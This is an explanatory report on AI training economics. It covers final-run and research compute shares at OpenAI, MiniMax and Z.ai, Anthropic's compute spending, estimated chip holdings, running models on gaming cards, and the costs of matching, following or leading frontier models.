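| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Final runs took between about a tenth and a quarter of total spending, even though OpenAI spent more than 20 times as much as either of the others. Final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending, because failed jobs and idle time between tests tend to make experiments use chips less efficiently.

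Companies behind the frontier may spend a smaller part of their budget on experiments, since they can copy what has worked for the leaders, but Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies. MiniMax fits the prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, as the share of its budget spent on final training runs is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, although this understates the true figure because the research spending on those models stays in the total.

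Anthropic's IPO filing suggests that research and development still accounts for most of its compute spending. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with less than a third going to serving customers. At the prices used here, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $210 million, which is under 5% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in those six months, so it could have trained several such models and still spent most of that money on other work.

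Total spending on compute has grown quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's Epoch AI analysis, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of its revenue. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

Epoch AI has also estimated how many chips the leading developers could use at the end of 2025. It counts them in H100 equivalents, so a chip with twice the H100's peak speed counts as two.

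| Company | H100 equivalents at the end of 2025 (estimated) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |
| Google | About 5 million, perhaps slightly under half for Google DeepMind |
| Meta | 2.3 million, perhaps half for frontier AI |

OpenAI had about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. These figures are the most reliable because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. The figures for Google and Meta include chips that had been sold but may not have been running yet.

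GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute would require about 400,000 H100 equivalents running for 90 days at 30% utilisation. OpenAI had roughly that many at the end of 2024 and roughly four times as many at the end of 2025.

### Running a model at home

Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training one. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, which then cost under $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. In December 2026, 自由時報 reported that Alibaba's first open-weight Qwen4 model can run on a card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

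This lag does not predict when people will be able to train such models at home. gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters, which at roughly 4 bits each fit easily in the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090. Generating each token takes about two operations for each of the model's 3.6 billion active parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 7 × 10^12 operations. The card can do that much arithmetic in under a tenth of a second, though reading the parameters from memory makes the answer take longer. Training the model on the same card would take about 115 years at full speed.

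The lag therefore depends on how much others spend on training. If it stays under a year, then before the end of 2027 gaming cards will be able to run models as good as those of late 2026, provided that a company pays to train such models and releases the parameters. The owner of a gaming card could use the model and make small changes to it, but couldn't train its successor.

### Matching, following and leading

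Matching the capability of older models is now cheap. An individual can pay to train a GPT-2-level model, and a university group can pay for a GPT-3-level one. The final training run for a GPT-4-level model costs around $0.6 million. If experiments take the same share of the budget as they did at MiniMax and Z.ai, the whole project needs about $3 million to $5 million of compute. A team that only wants to reproduce a known result would probably need less, since it can skip most of the experiments, but a team with no stronger model to learn from may need more.

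Developing a good open-weight model some months behind the leaders takes on the order of $100 million a year. Applying the same shares to DeepSeek V4 Pro's $20 million run gives $90 million to $160 million of research compute, close to what MiniMax and Z.ai reported spending. Followers also rely on the leaders' publications and, in some cases, the outputs of the leaders' models, so their costs would rise if the leading companies managed to keep both to themselves.

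Developing a leading AI model costs billions of dollars. The final training run may cost from under $200 million to about $2 billion, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic was already spending on research compute at a rate of more than $9 billion a year. The leading companies also make very long commitments. Downing puts Anthropic's chip contracts at $800 billion.

The cost of renting doesn't show the full investment, because someone has to build the data centre first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. OpenAI had about 0.9 million H100 equivalents per gigawatt at the end of 2025. At that ratio, the 400,000 needed for GPT-6 Astra would need a data centre costing about $17 billion, or less with newer chips, which do more work for the same power.

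These are the amounts that leading companies spend, and the smallest budget that could produce a leading model may be lower. A large budget also doesn't guarantee the lead. Meta owned more AI chips at the end of 2025 than OpenAI rented, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as still trying to catch up. That spring, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents.
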